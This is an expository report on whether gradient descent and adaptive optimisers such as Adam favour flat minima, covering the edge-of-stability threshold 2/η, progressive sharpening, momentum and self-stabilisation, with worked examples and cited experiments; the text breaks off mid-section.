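# The implicit bias of gradient descent toward flat minima, and whether adaptive methods lose it

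## What does it mean for an optimiser to prefer flat minima?

Gradient descent is the basic procedure for training neural networks. It changes the network's adjustable numbers, the weights, a little at a time to reduce the network's error on a set of examples. A large network can usually fit its examples in many ways, and the optimiser, the rule for updating the weights, influences which fit training produces. This preference among solutions is called implicit bias, and it appears nowhere in the error formula. One much-studied candidate is a bias toward flat minima, where the error stays low when the weights shift slightly, rather than rising steeply as it does at a sharp minimum.

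Practitioners often train networks with Adam or another adaptive method, which gives every weight its own step size. Researchers disagree about whether these methods keep the bias toward flat minima, partly because they mean different things by that bias.

### Loss, gradient and step

The training loss L(w) measures how badly a network with weights w does on its training data. It is an average of M terms, one for each example. If the network has n weights, the gradient ∇L(w) is the list of n partial derivatives, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent steps the opposite way:

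wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇L(wₜ)

The number η is the step size, or learning rate.

Full-batch gradient descent computes every gradient on all M examples, which is wasteful when the dataset is large. Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky point out in their lecture slides, *Overview of mini-batch gradient descent*, that the gradient on one half of a highly redundant dataset is almost identical to the gradient on the other half, so one may as well update after each half. Mini-batch stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes this further and computes each gradient on a small random sample, usually of 32 to 512 examples (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016, *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*). The sample gradient is a noisy estimate of the full one. Much of the theory below concerns the full-batch case, which has no such noise.

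Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running average of past ones. Writing gₜ for the gradient at step t,

mₜ = β1 mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β1) gₜ,  wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η mₜ

Gradients that keep changing sign largely cancel in the average, while gradients with the same sign add up. An older convention omits the factor (1 − β1), so at the common setting β1 = 0.9 the same η produces steps ten times as large. This difference matters when comparing formulas from different papers.

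### Many minima with the same loss

Each training example requires the network's output to equal a target, which gives one equation in the weights. With n weights and d examples, there are d equations in n unknowns, so when n exceeds d the solutions should form a surface of dimension n − d. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved this for networks with smooth activation functions and losses built from powers of the error, though the training targets may need an arbitrarily small change. The theorem does not cover cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. By this count, a network with a million weights and one output, trained on ten thousand examples, would have a 990,000-dimensional set of perfect fits, provided it can fit the data at all.

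That set need not be connected. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged, so a network just large enough to fit its data has many separate but equivalent minima. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) proves that one extra neuron per layer is enough to join them into a single connected set. A connected set of weights that all reach the minimum training loss is called a minimiser manifold.

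Since the loss is equal everywhere on the manifold, the endpoint of a run depends on the starting weights, the step size and the update rule. The textbook example is linear regression with more unknowns than equations, where gradient descent from zero converges to the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, even though the loss does not penalise large weights.

### Curvature and the 2/η threshold

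Take a single weight x and the loss L(x) = ½Sx². Its derivative is Sx, its second derivative is S everywhere, and its minimum lies at 0. One step of gradient descent gives

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηSxₜ = (1 − ηS) xₜ

so t steps multiply the starting value by (1 − ηS)ᵗ. This shrinks to zero exactly when 1 − ηS lies between −1 and 1, which for positive S means S < 2/η. If S is below 1/η the weight slides in from one side. Between 1/η and 2/η it jumps over the minimum at every step and lands a little closer on the far side. Above 2/η every jump lands farther out, and the weight oscillates with exponentially growing size. The value 2/η is the stability threshold of gradient descent.

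With n weights, the second derivatives form an n-by-n matrix, the Hessian H, with entries Hᵢⱼ = ∂²L/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ. The matrix is symmetric, so it has n mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent moves along each eigenvector independently, as it would on the one-weight parabola with that eigenvalue in place of S. The largest eigenvalue is the sharpness, and it determines whether the whole run is stable at a given learning rate.

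*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur et al., 2021) illustrates the stability threshold, 2/η, with a bowl whose curvatures are 20 and 1. At η = 0.09 the threshold is 22.2. Each step multiplies the steep coordinate by −0.8 and the shallow one by 0.91, so the run converges. At η = 0.11 the threshold drops to 18.2 and the steep factor becomes −1.2, so that coordinate grows about sixfold in ten steps and the run diverges. The shallow coordinate still shrinks, and faster than before, because its factor is now 0.89. The steepest direction therefore limits the step size for every direction, however many there are.

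Momentum moves the threshold. In the older convention, substituting one update into the next on the parabola gives

xₜ₊₁ = (1 + β1 − ηS) xₜ − β1 xₜ₋₁

A solution that flips sign at every step without growing or shrinking exists when ηS = 2 + 2β1, so the threshold on S is (2 + 2β1)/η. In the averaged convention, the threshold is (2 + 2β1)/((1 − β1)η), or 38/η at β1 = 0.9.

Near any point, a second-order Taylor expansion approximates a neural network's loss by a quadratic with the Hessian at that point. Gradient descent on this quadratic would diverge if the sharpness exceeded 2/η. The approximation breaks down once the oscillation is large, so what happens on the real loss has to be determined by experiment. In practice, the sharpness does rise to 2/η during training. Cohen and colleagues use "sharpness" only for the top eigenvalue of the Hessian and warn that other authors use it for other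 quantities. This report uses the word in the same sense, with "raw sharpness" where a contrast is needed.

### Giving each weight its own step

Gradients in a deep network differ greatly in size from layer to layer, and a single η suits some weights badly. An old remedy, rprop, uses only the sign of each gradient. Hinton and colleagues explain why it fails with mini-batches. Suppose a weight receives a gradient of +0.1 on nine batches and −0.9 on the tenth. The average is zero and the weight ought to stay put, but rprop makes nine moves one way and a single move of about the same size back. RMSProp repairs this by dividing by something that changes slowly from batch to batch, the square root of a running average of squared gradients:

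νₜ = β2 νₜ₋₁ + (1 − β2) gₜ²

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η gₜ / (√νₜ + ε)

All operations act on each weight separately. The decay rate β2 (0.9 in the slides) sets how much weight the average gives to older values, so a smaller β2 means faster adaptation. The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, added momentum and a correction for the start of training:

mₜ = β1 mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β1) gₜ

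m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β1ᵗ),  ν̂ₜ = νₜ / (1 − β2ᵗ)

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η m̂ₜ / (√ν̂ₜ + ε)

Adam's default settings are η = 0.001, β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. It needs bias correction because both of its moving averages start at zero. After one step, the average of squared gradients, ν₁, is only 0.001 times g₁², and dividing by 1 − 0.999 gives g₁².

The preconditioner is the matrix whose inverse rescales the gradient. For RMSProp, and for Adam once the bias correction has faded, it is P = diag(√ν) + εI, a diagonal matrix with one entry per weight. RMSProp's update is wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηP⁻¹gₜ, and Adam's uses mₜ in place of gₜ. If two weights have steady gradients of 10 and 0.01, then at η = 0.001 plain gradient descent moves them by 0.01 and 0.00001 per step, while Adam moves both by about 0.001.

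It is often easier to work with the scaled preconditioner Q = P/η, whose inverse holds the actual step size of each weight. (*How does RMSProp work?*, a companion page to a paper on these dynamics, uses the letter P for this Q.) In *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) call the largest eigenvalue of P⁻¹H the preconditioned sharpness, and it replaces raw sharpness when the optimiser uses a preconditioner. The formula for P contains gradients but no second derivatives, so any link between Adam's step sizes and the curvature of the loss must be indirect.

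### A loss with two weights

The smallest network with a whole curve of minima has one input, one hidden neuron and one output, all linear. If the input is 1 and the target is 1, the network computes xy and the loss is

L(x, y) = ½(1 − xy)²

The gradient is ((xy − 1)y, (xy − 1)x). It vanishes on the curve xy = 1, where the loss is zero, and at the origin, which is a saddle. The Hessian has rows (y², 2xy − 1) and (2xy − 1, x²). On the curve, the off-diagonal entries equal 1, the determinant is x²y² − 1 = 0 and the trace is x² + y². The eigenvalues are therefore 0, in the direction along the curve, and x² + y², which is the sharpness. The sharpness has a minimum of 2 at the balanced points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and it grows without bound toward either end of each branch.

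At η = 0.5 the threshold is 4, so the minimum at (1, 1), with sharpness 2, is stable, and the one at (4, 0.25), with sharpness 16.06, is unstable. In a run started at (4, 0.26), slightly off the curve of minima, xy − 1 goes from 0.04 to −0.28, then 1.98, then −11.6, and the run diverges. A run started at (1, 1.04) has the same initial error, but xy − 1 goes to −0.001 in a single step.

| Step size η | Threshold 2/η | Stable minima with x > 0 |
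|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | x from 0.22 to 4.47 |
| 0.5 | 4 | x from 0.52 to 1.93 |
| 0.9 | 2.22 | x from 0.79 to 1.26 |
| above 1 | below 2 | none |

*a phase portrait of gradient descent on a 1-hidden linear neuron* (Gonon, Mușat, Maass Martinez and Boumal, 2026) maps the shrinking arc in detail, then repeats the calculation for any smooth loss with a valley of minima that is quadratic across its width. To first order, a step multiplies the displacement across the valley by I − ηH and leaves the position along the valley unchanged. A minimum in the valley can therefore attract nearby runs only if its sharpness is below 2/η. The paper adds that this local argument shows which minima are stable, but not which of them a given run will reach.

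### A limit and a force

"Bias toward flat minima" can mean a limit on where the optimiser can stay or a force that lowers curvature while the weights are moving, and both occur with the xy loss.

The limit is the 2/η rule. *Minimal sharpness and l2 norm at stable learning rates* (2026), a second post by the same four authors, cites a theorem of Bolte, Le and Pauwels that makes the rule exact for a broad class of smooth losses. For almost every step size and starting point, a run that converges does so at a point whose Hessian eigenvalues all lie between 0 and 2/η. The rule doesn't distinguish between minima below this threshold. At η = 0.1, for example, both (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) are stable, and the rule gives no reason to expect one over the other.

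The force shows up in the imbalance x² − y². Writing n = xy − 1, a gradient step changes x to x − ηyn and y to y − ηxn. Square both and subtract, and the cross terms cancel:

new imbalance = (x² − y²)(1 − η²n²)

As long as η|n| is below √2, any step taken off the curve shrinks the imbalance. On the curve, a smaller imbalance means lower sharpness, since (x² + y²)² = (x² − y²)² + 4. At η = 0.5, a single step removes a quarter of the imbalance when n = 1 and a quarter of one per cent when n = 0.1. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, preserves the imbalance exactly, so the shrinkage comes from taking finite steps. *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima* (Beneventano and Woodworth, 2025) proves that gradient descent ends at lower sharpness than gradient flow for a two-layer linear network with one input and one output. It also finds a trade-off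 between the speed of convergence and the strength of the effect. The formula suggests that this is because a run that stays off the curve for longer has more steps in which to lose imbalance.

In the second post, Gonon and colleagues ran gradient descent from a grid of starting points in a disk of radius 3. The median final sharpness stayed near the minimum of 2 at every stable step size they tried, and almost no run ended near its stability threshold until η passed 0.9. In this example, then, the flatness came mostly from the force, and the limit seldom came into play. The pattern breaks down at very large step sizes. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) studies a related factorisation problem and reports that, near the critical step size, the minimum reached depends so sensitively on the starting point that no simple bias toward flatness remains.

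In larger networks the force acts as an implicit curvature penalty. Oscillation or noise pushes the weights toward lower curvature, even though the loss contains no such term. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, find this penalty in adaptive methods as well as in plain gradient descent. An optimiser that shortens its steps in steep directions may lose the limit on raw sharpness, so it can remain at a sharp minimum where gradient descent could not, but it can still be pushed toward lower curvature on the way there.

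### Where the idea came from

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced the idea of a flat minimum in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994) and set it out fully in *Flat Minima* (1997). They defined it as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays roughly constant. Weights in such a region need little precision, so the network can be described in fewer bits, and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that simpler networks should overfit less. Their algorithm added a term to the training objective that explicitly favoured flat regions.

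The case for an implicit preference came largely from Keskar and colleagues, whose main experiments used Adam to train six networks with batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the dataset. Training accuracy was high with both batch sizes, but large-batch training scored between 0.2 and 5.3 percentage points lower on test data and ended at much sharper minima. Whether the sharpness caused the lower test accuracy is still contested. They measured sharpness as the highest loss inside a small box around the final weights, which is related to the top Hessian eigenvalue but takes less compute. On one convolutional network it was about 9 for small batches and 925 for large ones. They argued that noise in small-batch gradients drives the weights out of sharp basins, a mechanism that the 2/η rule does not depend on.

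## Is gradient descent kept out of high-curvature regions?

Full-batch gradient descent stays out of regions much sharper than 2/η for nearly every network and practical step size η that researchers have tried. Sharpness usually rises until it reaches this threshold, so gradient descent does not avoid those regions by drifting toward flatter ones. Cohen and colleagues showed both in their 2021 experiments.

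### The climb to 2/η

Cohen and colleagues' main test case was a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons and tanh activations. They trained it on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and measured the sharpness during training. One run used squared error and a step size of 2/600, which puts the stability threshold at 600. After a brief dip, the sharpness rose for the rest of the run, but it was still below 600 when the network reached 99% training accuracy. They call this rise progressive sharpening.

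At η = 0.01 the threshold is 200, and the sharpness climbed to 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the top eigenvector of the Hessian with growing amplitude, as they would on a quadratic. For about 215 steps the oscillation was too small to affect the loss, and then the loss spiked. The run would have diverged on a true quadratic, but here the loss started falling again, unevenly, and the sharpness stayed at or just above 200 for the rest of training. This regime, in which sharpness hovers at the threshold while the loss still falls over the long run, is called the edge of stability. The next section covers the feedback in the loss surface that prevents divergence.

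The quadratic approximation fails only once a run reaches the edge. The experimenters showed this by interrupting training at six points and continuing from each on the local quadratic instead of the real loss. When they started from the three points before the edge, the two versions stayed almost identical, but when they started from the three points after it, the quadratic version quickly diverged.

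Runs with different step sizes also follow the same path at first, that of gradient flow. Plotted against time (the number of steps multiplied by η), the sharpness curves for this network coincide until each reaches its own limit of 2/η. Let S₀ be the initial sharpness and S_max the highest sharpness along the gradient flow path. If η is below 2/S_max, the run never reaches its limit. If η is between 2/S_max and 2/S₀, the run follows gradient flow until its sharpness reaches 2/η and then leaves that path.

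In standard image networks, S_max is very large. Cohen and colleagues followed gradient flow for three of these networks on the full CIFAR-10 dataset. They could finish only one, because the numerical method has to take tiny steps where the curvature is high.

| Network | Sharpness at start | Highest sharpness seen | Training accuracy by then | Steps needed at a stable η | Steps needed at a larger η |
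|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG with batch normalisation | 6.3 | 2227.6 | 99% | 16,622 | 329 |
| VGG without it | 0.64 | 2461.8 | 37.1% | 9,876 | 355 |
| ResNet | 1.07 | 760.6 | 43.2% | 26,923 | 99 |

The larger step size for the first VGG, a convolutional network, was 0.16, so its threshold (2 divided by the step size) was 12.5. Gradient descent therefore stayed in a region roughly 180 times less sharp than the peak of the gradient flow path. It still trained the network to the same accuracy, and did so fifty times faster than any stable step size would allow.

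Cohen and colleagues trained the small tanh network with η reset to 1/S at every iteration, so that the step shrank as the sharpness rose. Textbooks treat this rule as close to ideal, but the network trained more slowly than with η fixed at its initial value, 1/S₀. They also tracked the six largest eigenvalues of the Hessian. Each rose and then levelled off, just above 2/η in the squared-error runs, so the limit applies in more than one direction.

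### Cutting the step size in mid-run

Sharpness could plateau at 2/η even if the step size isn't holding it down. The network might have nearly finished fitting its data, or each step size might lead to a part of weight space that happens to have matching curvature. To distinguish these explanations, Cohen and colleagues trained the tanh network at η = 2/200 until its sharpness settled at 200, then cut the step size to 2/300 at iteration 6,000. The sharpness immediately began to rise and leveled off at 300.

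This is the strongest evidence that gradient descent is kept out of high-curvature regions, because only the step size changed. A plateau caused by the loss surface alone would have continued after the cut. Sharpness instead rose immediately, which means it had tended to increase all along and the old step size had been blocking it. The result held for a fully connected and a convolutional network, each with two loss functions, though some runs finished training before they reached the new threshold.

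An earlier experiment with mini-batches suggests how training limits curvature. In *On the Relation Between the Sharpest Directions of DNN Loss*, Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2018) trained a small convolutional network with SGD for four epochs, then continued training in several ways. When they removed the part of each step along the top eigenvector, the network reached about the same loss in a sharper region. When they kept only that part, it moved to a flatter region but its loss went up. So movement along the sharpest direction holds the curvature down, though it does little to reduce the loss.

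### Momentum moves the ceiling

The previous section derived a threshold of (2 + 2β1)/η for momentum in the older convention, also called heavy-ball or Polyak momentum. Nesterov momentum is a variant that computes the gradient at the point where the running average is about to carry the weights. On the one-weight parabola it gives

xₜ₊₁ = (1 + β1)(1 − ηS) xₜ − β1(1 − ηS) xₜ₋₁

The same sign-flipping solution now requires −1 = (1 + 2β1)(1 − ηS), so the threshold is (2 + 2β1)/((1 + 2β1)η). At the same η, the two kinds of momentum therefore move the threshold in opposite directions. This comparison is a little misleading because the older convention makes the effective step ten times as large at β1 = 0.9. At equal effective steps, both kinds raise the threshold.

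| Method (β1 = 0.9) | Threshold | At η = 0.01 | At effective step 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 2/η | 200 | 200 |
| Heavy-ball momentum | 3.8/η | 380 | 3,800 |
| Nesterov momentum | 1.357/η | 136 | 1,357 |

Cohen and colleagues tested both formulas at β1 = 0.9 on four architectures with two loss functions each. In every case the sharpness rose to the predicted value, then either settled just above it or oscillated around it.

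Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, extended the comparison to ten optimisers without adaptive scaling. They trained a small fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with batches of 4,096 images, for 200,000 steps per run, at step sizes spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. The final sharpness followed almost the same curve for every optimiser when plotted against the effective step, and each optimiser left the curve only where it met its own threshold. The shape of the curve differed between the three architectures. The sharpness therefore rises to a level set by the model and the data, unless it reaches the optimiser's threshold first.

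### Who saw it first

Several groups had seen parts of this before 2021. Xing, Arpit and colleagues (2018), in *A Walk with SGD*, ran full-batch gradient descent on a VGG network and measured the loss at ten points on the line segment between the weights before and after each step. After about 15 steps, the loss was lowest somewhere between the two ends of each segment. After about 20 steps, successive gradients pointed in nearly opposite directions. They concluded that the weights were bouncing between the walls of a valley.

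According to Cohen and colleagues, Wu, Ma and E found in the same year that full-batch gradient descent reached solutions with sharpness approximately equal to 2/η, although stability requires only that sharpness be no higher than this. Progressive sharpening explains the match, because sharpness that rises until it reaches the stability limit tends to end up near it.

Jastrzębski and colleagues, working mostly with SGD, found that the largest eigenvalues grow to a peak early in training, and that the peak is lower and comes sooner when the step is larger or the batch smaller. They also trained a ResNet with full batches on about 2,500 images, and its curvature grew until the accuracy suddenly dropped, which in hindsight looks like the run crossing its threshold.

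In *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Jastrzębski and different co-authors then assumed that sharpness rises while the optimiser is stable and falls once it is not. For full-batch training, this amounts to the edge of stability, and Cohen and colleagues credit them with the conjecture. However, they ran no full-batch experiments, and their stability condition for SGD was far from exact.

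### Where the pattern weakens or fails

The limit has no effect when η is below 2/S_max, and that range is wide for networks whose sharpness barely rises. Cohen and colleagues trained networks of 32 to 1,024 neurons per layer on cross-entropy loss, starting from five random initialisations at each width, and found that wider networks sharpened less. This agrees with a theoretical result that, under one way of scaling the weights, the Hessian of an infinitely wide network hardly changes during training. Yoo, Song and Yun (2025), in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, found that the trend may not hold for squared error. The standard networks in the table above still sharpen greatly at the widths people use.

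Easy tasks are a clearer exception. Cohen and colleagues fitted a small network to 20 points on polynomial curves of increasing degree. Sharpness grew by a factor of 1.2 at degree three, 3.2 at degree four and 63.5 at degree five. It also grew less on small datasets and in shallow networks.

With cross-entropy loss, sharpness drops near the end of training. In the two-class case, let p be the probability that the network gives the correct class. The curvature of the loss with respect to the network's output is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and about 0.01 when p = 0.99. To a good approximation, each example contributes to the Hessian this curvature times a matrix that measures how strongly the output responds to the weights. Late in training, the network classifies most examples correctly, and gradient descent can reduce the loss further by scaling up the last layer, which pushes p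 toward 1 and p(1 − p) toward 0. The sharpness therefore falls, even though progressive sharpening continues in the response matrix, which keeps growing throughout.

Early in training, sharpness sometimes falls before it rises, and the fall is steep for networks that combine batch normalisation with squared error. Lee and Lee add that progressive sharpening does not occur if the step size is so large that the sharpness settles below its starting value. Networks with ReLU activations, which have a kink at zero, sometimes become unstable slightly before the sharpness reaches 2/η, possibly because a quadratic approximates the loss poorly near a kink.

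### Why sharpness rises

Sharpness rises under small steps exactly when −⟨∇L, ∇S⟩ is positive, that is, when a step that lowers the loss also raises the sharpness. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) connects this condition with feature learning, the process by which a network changes its internal representation of the data. The condition does not explain why lowering the loss so often raises the sharpness, and the explanations so far come from very small models.

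Even the two-weight loss ½(1 − xy)² shows the pattern. While the weights are equal, the eigenvalues of the Hessian are 1 − x² and 3x² − 1, and the sharpness is the larger of the two. If both weights start at 0.1, the sharpness starts at 0.99, falls to 0.5 when x² = 0.5, and then climbs to 2 at the minimum. The weights have to grow to fit the target, and a larger weight makes the output more sensitive to changes in the other.

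Yoo and colleagues turned this into a prediction for real data. Their model is a chain of D linear layers with one neuron each, whose first layer reads the whole input. They split the N training inputs into independent directions, with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and write dᵢ for the part of the labels that lies along direction i. The difficulty of the dataset is then

Q = Σ dᵢ²/σᵢ²

Q is large when the labels depend on faint directions of the input, because reading a faint signal takes large weights. Those same weights also amplify the strongest direction, and there they produce curvature. When the layers have weights of equal size, the sharpness at the end of training is close to

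Ŝ = (σ₁²/N) Q^((D−1)/D)

For CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs, Q averages 0.22 with 100 images, 1.70 with 300 and 44.44 with 1,000, so sharpness should rise more when training on larger datasets. The effect of depth should depend only on the size of Q. With 1,000 images, going from two layers to five raises the predicted sharpness from 5,243 to 16,391. With 100 images, Q is below 1, and the same increase in depth lowers the predicted sharpness from 365 to 231.

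The formula's predictions still correlate with sharpness in networks that break its assumptions. Yoo and colleagues trained fully connected networks 50 times on different subsets and compared the final sharpness with Ŝ. The correlation was 0.99 for a five-layer linear network of width 2,048 and 0.81 for a four-layer tanh network of width 1,024 on photographs of house numbers. The absolute values did not match, so Ŝ is better at ranking datasets by final sharpness than at predicting its value.

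Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening*, reduced the same mechanism to three weights and proved what happens at the limit as well. Their network sees a large input feature that is irrelevant to the target and a small one that determines it completely. With λ₁ and λ₂ as the variances of the two features, the loss is

L = ½λ₁(αβ₁)² + ½λ₂(αβ₂ − 1)²

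The network fits the target when αβ₂ = 1, so α grows from its small starting value. But α also multiplies the irrelevant feature, and the sharpness always lies between λ₁α² and 1.12λ₁α². Learning the useful feature therefore increases the loss's curvature along the irrelevant one. For suitable starting weights and a cap on the size of β₁, Liu and colleagues proved that the sharpness rises past 2/η to at least 2.37/η, falls back to about 2/η, and never exceeds 4.71/η. Their design was inspired by Rosenfeld and Risteski's work on image classifiers, which traced the oscillations at the edge of stability to strong features, such as background colour, that have little to do with the label.

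Sharpness can also rise because of the loss function. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that, in a tiny classifier with logistic loss, sharpness rises at every step until it passes 2/η, given a step size of at least 0.9 and suitable starting weights. The predicted probabilities p on key examples move toward 1/2, which raises p(1 − p) and therefore sharpness. Late in training, the same factor shrinks and lowers sharpness.

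*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) finds that unevenly distributed label noise is another source of sharpening when SGD trains deep linear networks. The analysis assumes small steps and does not cover the edge of stability. The explanations fit together fairly well for linear networks, but none of them derives a rise like the VGG's from 6.3 to 2,227.6.

### Transformers and language models

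The 2021 experiments included one small language model, a two-layer transformer trained to predict the next word on the WikiText-2 corpus. Over 15,000 full-batch steps, its sharpness rose to 2/η at each step size and stayed there. Unlike the tanh network, the transformer left the gradient flow path from the start, well before its sharpness reached 2/η.

Large language models are harder to test, because they are trained with mini-batches and an adaptive optimiser, and nobody can compute their full Hessian. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) used local simulations instead. At a saved checkpoint, they froze the optimiser's per-weight scaling and replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation. They then ran the optimiser on that quadratic at a range of step sizes to find the smallest one at which the weights diverged. If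 this critical step size is close to the one used in training, training is at the edge of stability. The threshold depends on curvature after the optimiser's rescaling, so it is a poor guide to raw sharpness.

The Hessian of a language model also has negative eigenvalues. A quadratic has no minimum along those directions, so the simulation would diverge at every step size. Cai and colleagues therefore first added a small quadratic penalty to cancel these eigenvalues, which after the opening phase of training were at most about a tenth the size of the largest positive one.

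They applied the test to more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs, using models of 43 million to 787 million weights and AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. At many checkpoints the critical step was close to the actual one. In one example the simulation stayed bounded at 0.8 and 1.0 times the training step and diverged at 1.2 times. Their smallest model was at this edge for much of training with batches of 512 and 1,024 sequences, but only in the early phase with batches of 256. Training also departed from the edge in the opposite direction at a very large peak step size of 0.04, where the critical step averaged only a tenth of the actual one and the model finished with a higher loss.

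Cai and colleagues also repeated the step-size cut at this scale. After an abrupt cut, the critical step was well above the new training step, so the run had left the edge. In some runs the critical step then fell until it matched the new training step, just as sharpness had climbed from 200 to 300 in the tanh network. When the cut was large enough, the run did not return to the edge before training ended.

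Language-model training normally lowers the step size toward the end, so the same loosening should occur in ordinary runs. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) measured the sharpness of pretrained models and found that it grew as the schedule reduced the step size. In two models, a rapid rise coincided with the final cooldown. A finished model can therefore be sharper than it was for most of training.

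## What pushes gradient descent back when curvature gets too high?

Gradient descent diverges on a quadratic whose curvature exceeds 2/η. On a neural network it begins to diverge in the same way, but then the sharpness drops and the run recovers. A quadratic approximation can't explain the drop because its curvature is the same everywhere. *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2023) explains it using the cubic term of the Taylor expansion. When the weights oscillate across a steep valley, this term makes each gradient step also move them toward lower sharpness. The paper calls this feedback self-stabilisation.

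### How oscillation lowers sharpness

Take a point w* in weight space with sharpness S, and let u be the top eigenvector of the Hessian there, scaled to length 1. Suppose the weights have swung a distance x along u, to w* + xu. (From here on, x is this distance and no longer a weight, as it was in the xy loss.) A Taylor expansion gives the gradient at the new point:

∇L(w* + xu) = ∇L(w*) + xSu + ½x²∇S + terms of order x³

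The term ∇L(w*) is the ordinary gradient. The term xSu comes from the Hessian. It sends the weights back along u, and when the curvature is high it sends them too far, which causes the oscillation. The term ½x²∇S comes from the third derivatives of the loss, which a quadratic approximation leaves out.

Taylor's formula gives this last term as ½x² times the gradient of uᵀHu, the curvature in the direction u. When u is the top eigenvector, this curvature is the sharpness. The eigenvector turns as the weights move, but it already points in the direction of greatest curvature, so a slight turn has no first-order effect on the curvature. The term is therefore ½x² times the gradient of the sharpness.

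A gradient descent step subtracts η times the whole expression, so it includes a small gradient descent step on the sharpness, with step size ½ηx². The xSu terms largely cancel over time because x changes sign from one step to the next. The sharpness terms add up, however, because x² is positive on both sides of the valley.

The loss ½vx² shows the effect with two variables, the position v along a valley and the distance x from its floor. The curvature across the valley is v, so the valley narrows as v grows. The derivative with respect to v is ½x², which is zero on the floor and positive on both walls. Any displacement from the floor therefore moves gradient descent toward smaller v, where the valley is wider. This pull grows with the square of the oscillation's size, from 0.005 at x = 0.1 to 0.5 at x = 1.

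### One cycle, step by step

To follow the feedback over many steps, let w* be a point where the sharpness has just reached 2/η. Damian and colleagues describe the motion around it with three quantities:

- α = −∇L · ∇S measures how strongly a descent step on the loss raises the sharpness. It is positive under progressive sharpening.
- β = ‖∇S‖² measures how strongly oscillation lowers the sharpness.
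- y = ∇S · (w − w*) is approximately the amount by which the current sharpness exceeds 2/η.

These α and β have nothing to do with Adam's decay rates. Along u, the weights move as they would on a quadratic with curvature 2/η + y, so each step multiplies x by 1 − η(2/η + y) = −(1 + ηy). The change in y is the dot product of ∇S with the step −η(∇L + ½x²∇S). The two updates are

x → −(1 + ηy) x

y → y + η(α − ½βx²)

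This version assumes that ∇S is perpendicular to u and that the Hessian is zero along ∇L and ∇S. The full analysis drops both assumptions.

The updates produce a cycle. While x is small, the sharpness rises by about ηα per step. Once it passes 2/η, y is positive and the oscillation grows exponentially. When |x| exceeds √(2α/β), the oscillation lowers the sharpness faster than training raises it. The oscillation is still large when the sharpness falls back to 2/η, so the sharpness keeps falling. This makes y negative, and the oscillation dies away. Then the sharpness starts to rise again.

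With α = β = 1 and η = 0.01, the threshold is 200 and the sharpness starts to fall once |x| passes √2. Starting from x = 0.1 and y = 0, one cycle takes about 600 steps:

| Step (approximate) | Sharpness | Size of x | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0.1 | Sharpness rises and the oscillation grows |
| 230 | 202.07 | 1.41 | Sharpness falls while the oscillation keeps growing |
| 300 | 200 | 3.8 | Both fall |
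| 370 | 197.93 | 1.41 | Sharpness rises while the oscillation keeps shrinking |
| 600 | 200 | 0.1 | The cycle repeats |

These values come from a smooth version of the updates that follows |x| and y in continuous time. It has the same form as the equations ecologists use for predators and prey, and it conserves the quantity

C = z − ln z − 1 + y²/α, where z = βx²/(2α)

At the start z = 0.005, which gives C = 4.303. The sharpness peaks when z = 1, where the terms in z cancel and y = √4.303 ≈ 2.07. The oscillation peaks when y = 0, at z = 7.29 and |x| ≈ 3.8.

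By the same formula, a smaller initial oscillation leads to a larger swing, because the sharpness has more time to rise before the oscillation is large enough to counter it. If x starts at one millionth, the sharpness peaks 5.2 above the threshold and |x| reaches 8.0.

In the smooth equations, the cycles repeat unchanged forever, while in the step-by-step updates their amplitude grows by a few per cent each time. In real networks with one eigenvalue at the threshold, the cycles shrink. In the experiments of Damian and colleagues, |x| settled at √(2α/β) after a few cycles. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, reproduced the shrinking in a two-variable loss by adding a term proportional to x³, which makes one wall of the valley steeper than the other. The cycles die out if this term is large enough and grow otherwise. It is still an open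 problem which property of neural network losses has the same effect.

### Gradient descent as a constrained problem

Self-stabilisation cancels only the part of the motion that would raise the sharpness. Gradient descent continues to lower the loss in the other directions. Over time it therefore acts as if it were solving a constrained problem:

minimise L(w) subject to S(w) ≤ 2/η

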